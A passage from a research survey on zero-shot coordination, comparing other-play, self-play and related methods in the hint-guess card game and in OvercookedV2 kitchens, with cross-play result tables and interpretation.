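They study such resemblances in a card game called hint-guess. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players see both hands, but only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the pair earns 1 point if the guesser picks a card identical to the target. If the target is 2B and the hinter has a 2B, most people would show it.

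The rules don't connect a 2B in the hinter's hand to a 2B in the guesser's hand. The hinter's cards serve only as signals, so swapping 2B and 3C among them, while leaving the guesser's cards alone, doesn't change the odds of any deal or the reward for any guess. The swap is therefore an environment symmetry. Other-play with the full symmetry group would have to treat a 2B hint as unrelated to a 2B target, and would discard the match between them, a clue that people find obvious.

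Ma and colleagues ran other-play with a smaller set of relabellings, which changed the numbers and letters throughout the guesser's view so that matching cards still matched. They also tested a network trained by ordinary self-play. This network receives the features of each possible action together with the observation, so it can compare a card it might play with the cards in the observation.

| Network and training | Self-play | Cross-play |
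|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, self-play | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network, other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary network, off-belief learning (level 1) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Network with action features, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Network with action features, runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Network with action features, runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Guessing at random scores 0.28. A guesser who ignored the hint and always picked the most common card in their hand would score about 0.37, so other-play's 0.35 is no evidence that its hints conveyed anything. With three cards in each hand, other-play scored 0.55 in cross-play, while always picking the most common card would score 0.44, so the hints probably helped a little.

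The other-play objective alone cannot explain the low scores, because the relabellings in this experiment allowed agents to match similar cards. The ordinary network probably struggled to learn to compare cards. When both players held the same three cards, so that the hinter could always show the target, other-play reached 0.90 in cross-play. The experiment is therefore better evidence about networks than about how much discarding labels lowers scores.

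The network with action features did not solve the coordination problem either. About half its runs learned to match similar cards, and the rest learned to match dissimilar ones. Agents from different groups almost always failed when paired, which explains the overall average of 0.37. Each rule is consistent, but the two are incompatible, like "repeat" and "switch" in the two-stage lever game.

The agents in the group that matched similar cards also learned a subtler inference. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. A hinter whose target was 1B would show 1B, so showing 3C must mean the target is 2A, although 3C and 2A have nothing in common. These agents made the inference every time, even with partners from other runs.

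To compare the agents with people, Ma and colleagues had ten students give hints in 150 games. Other students guessed correctly 75% of the time, and agents that matched similar cards did so 77% of the time. Agents with ordinary networks barely did better than chance. But the researchers had first selected the group of agents whose rule people share. An agent from the other group would have misread most of the students' hints, and self-play would not have revealed the problem.

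### Other-play in OvercookedV2

The cooking tasks in OvercookedV2 combine several of these difficulties. Gessler and colleagues point out that no single set of symmetries fits the whole environment, because the symmetries depend on the kitchen. For other-play, they randomly swapped the two recipe ingredients in each agent's observations. They tested ten seeds of each method in six kitchens of three kinds:

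- in "grounded coordination" kitchens, a cook who sees the recipe can pay to reveal it to the other;
- in "test-time protocol" kitchens, the cooks have no such button and learn only whether a delivery was correct, so they must work out the meaning of signals as they play;
- in "demo cook" kitchens, a cook can infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

The table gives the average scores. "Varied starts" means self-play in which episodes begin from states that other pairs have reached.

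| Kitchen | Self-play agents, cross-play | Other-play agents, self-play | Other-play agents, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Fictitious co-play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | 122 | 4 | −17 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | 121 | −9 | −16 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | 121 | −3 | −55 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | 175 | −11 | −12 | 23 |
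| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 149 | 47 | 112 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 162 | 62 | 60 | 13 |

Other-play raised cross-play scores in every kitchen, by 3 to 78 points, but in the first four its agents still scored about zero on average with unfamiliar partners. Scores varied greatly between pairs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

The high self-play scores show that other-play agents still relied on conventions. One likely reason is that swapping the names of the ingredients does not change their positions. If the onions are always on the left, an agent can refer to them by position, whatever they are called in its observations.

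Other failures had little to do with conventions. In the simple demo cook kitchen, training from varied starting states raised the cross-play average to 112, more than twice the average for other-play. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the cause with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and the one that lights up shows Bob which animal Alice saw, so he can always guess correctly without a prior agreement. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because each Bob had seen only the buttons that his own Alice preferred. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed perfectly with every partner.

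The agents' view of the kitchen also matters. Benintendi and colleagues repeated the simple demo cook test with images centred on the agent, which make it harder to refer to fixed positions. Other-play's cross-play average rose from 47 in the original study to 116.8, but plain IPPO self-play also rose, from 36 to 104.2. The two studies differ in other ways, but in both, other-play led plain self-play by only 11 to 13 points, far less than the apparent gain from the change of view.
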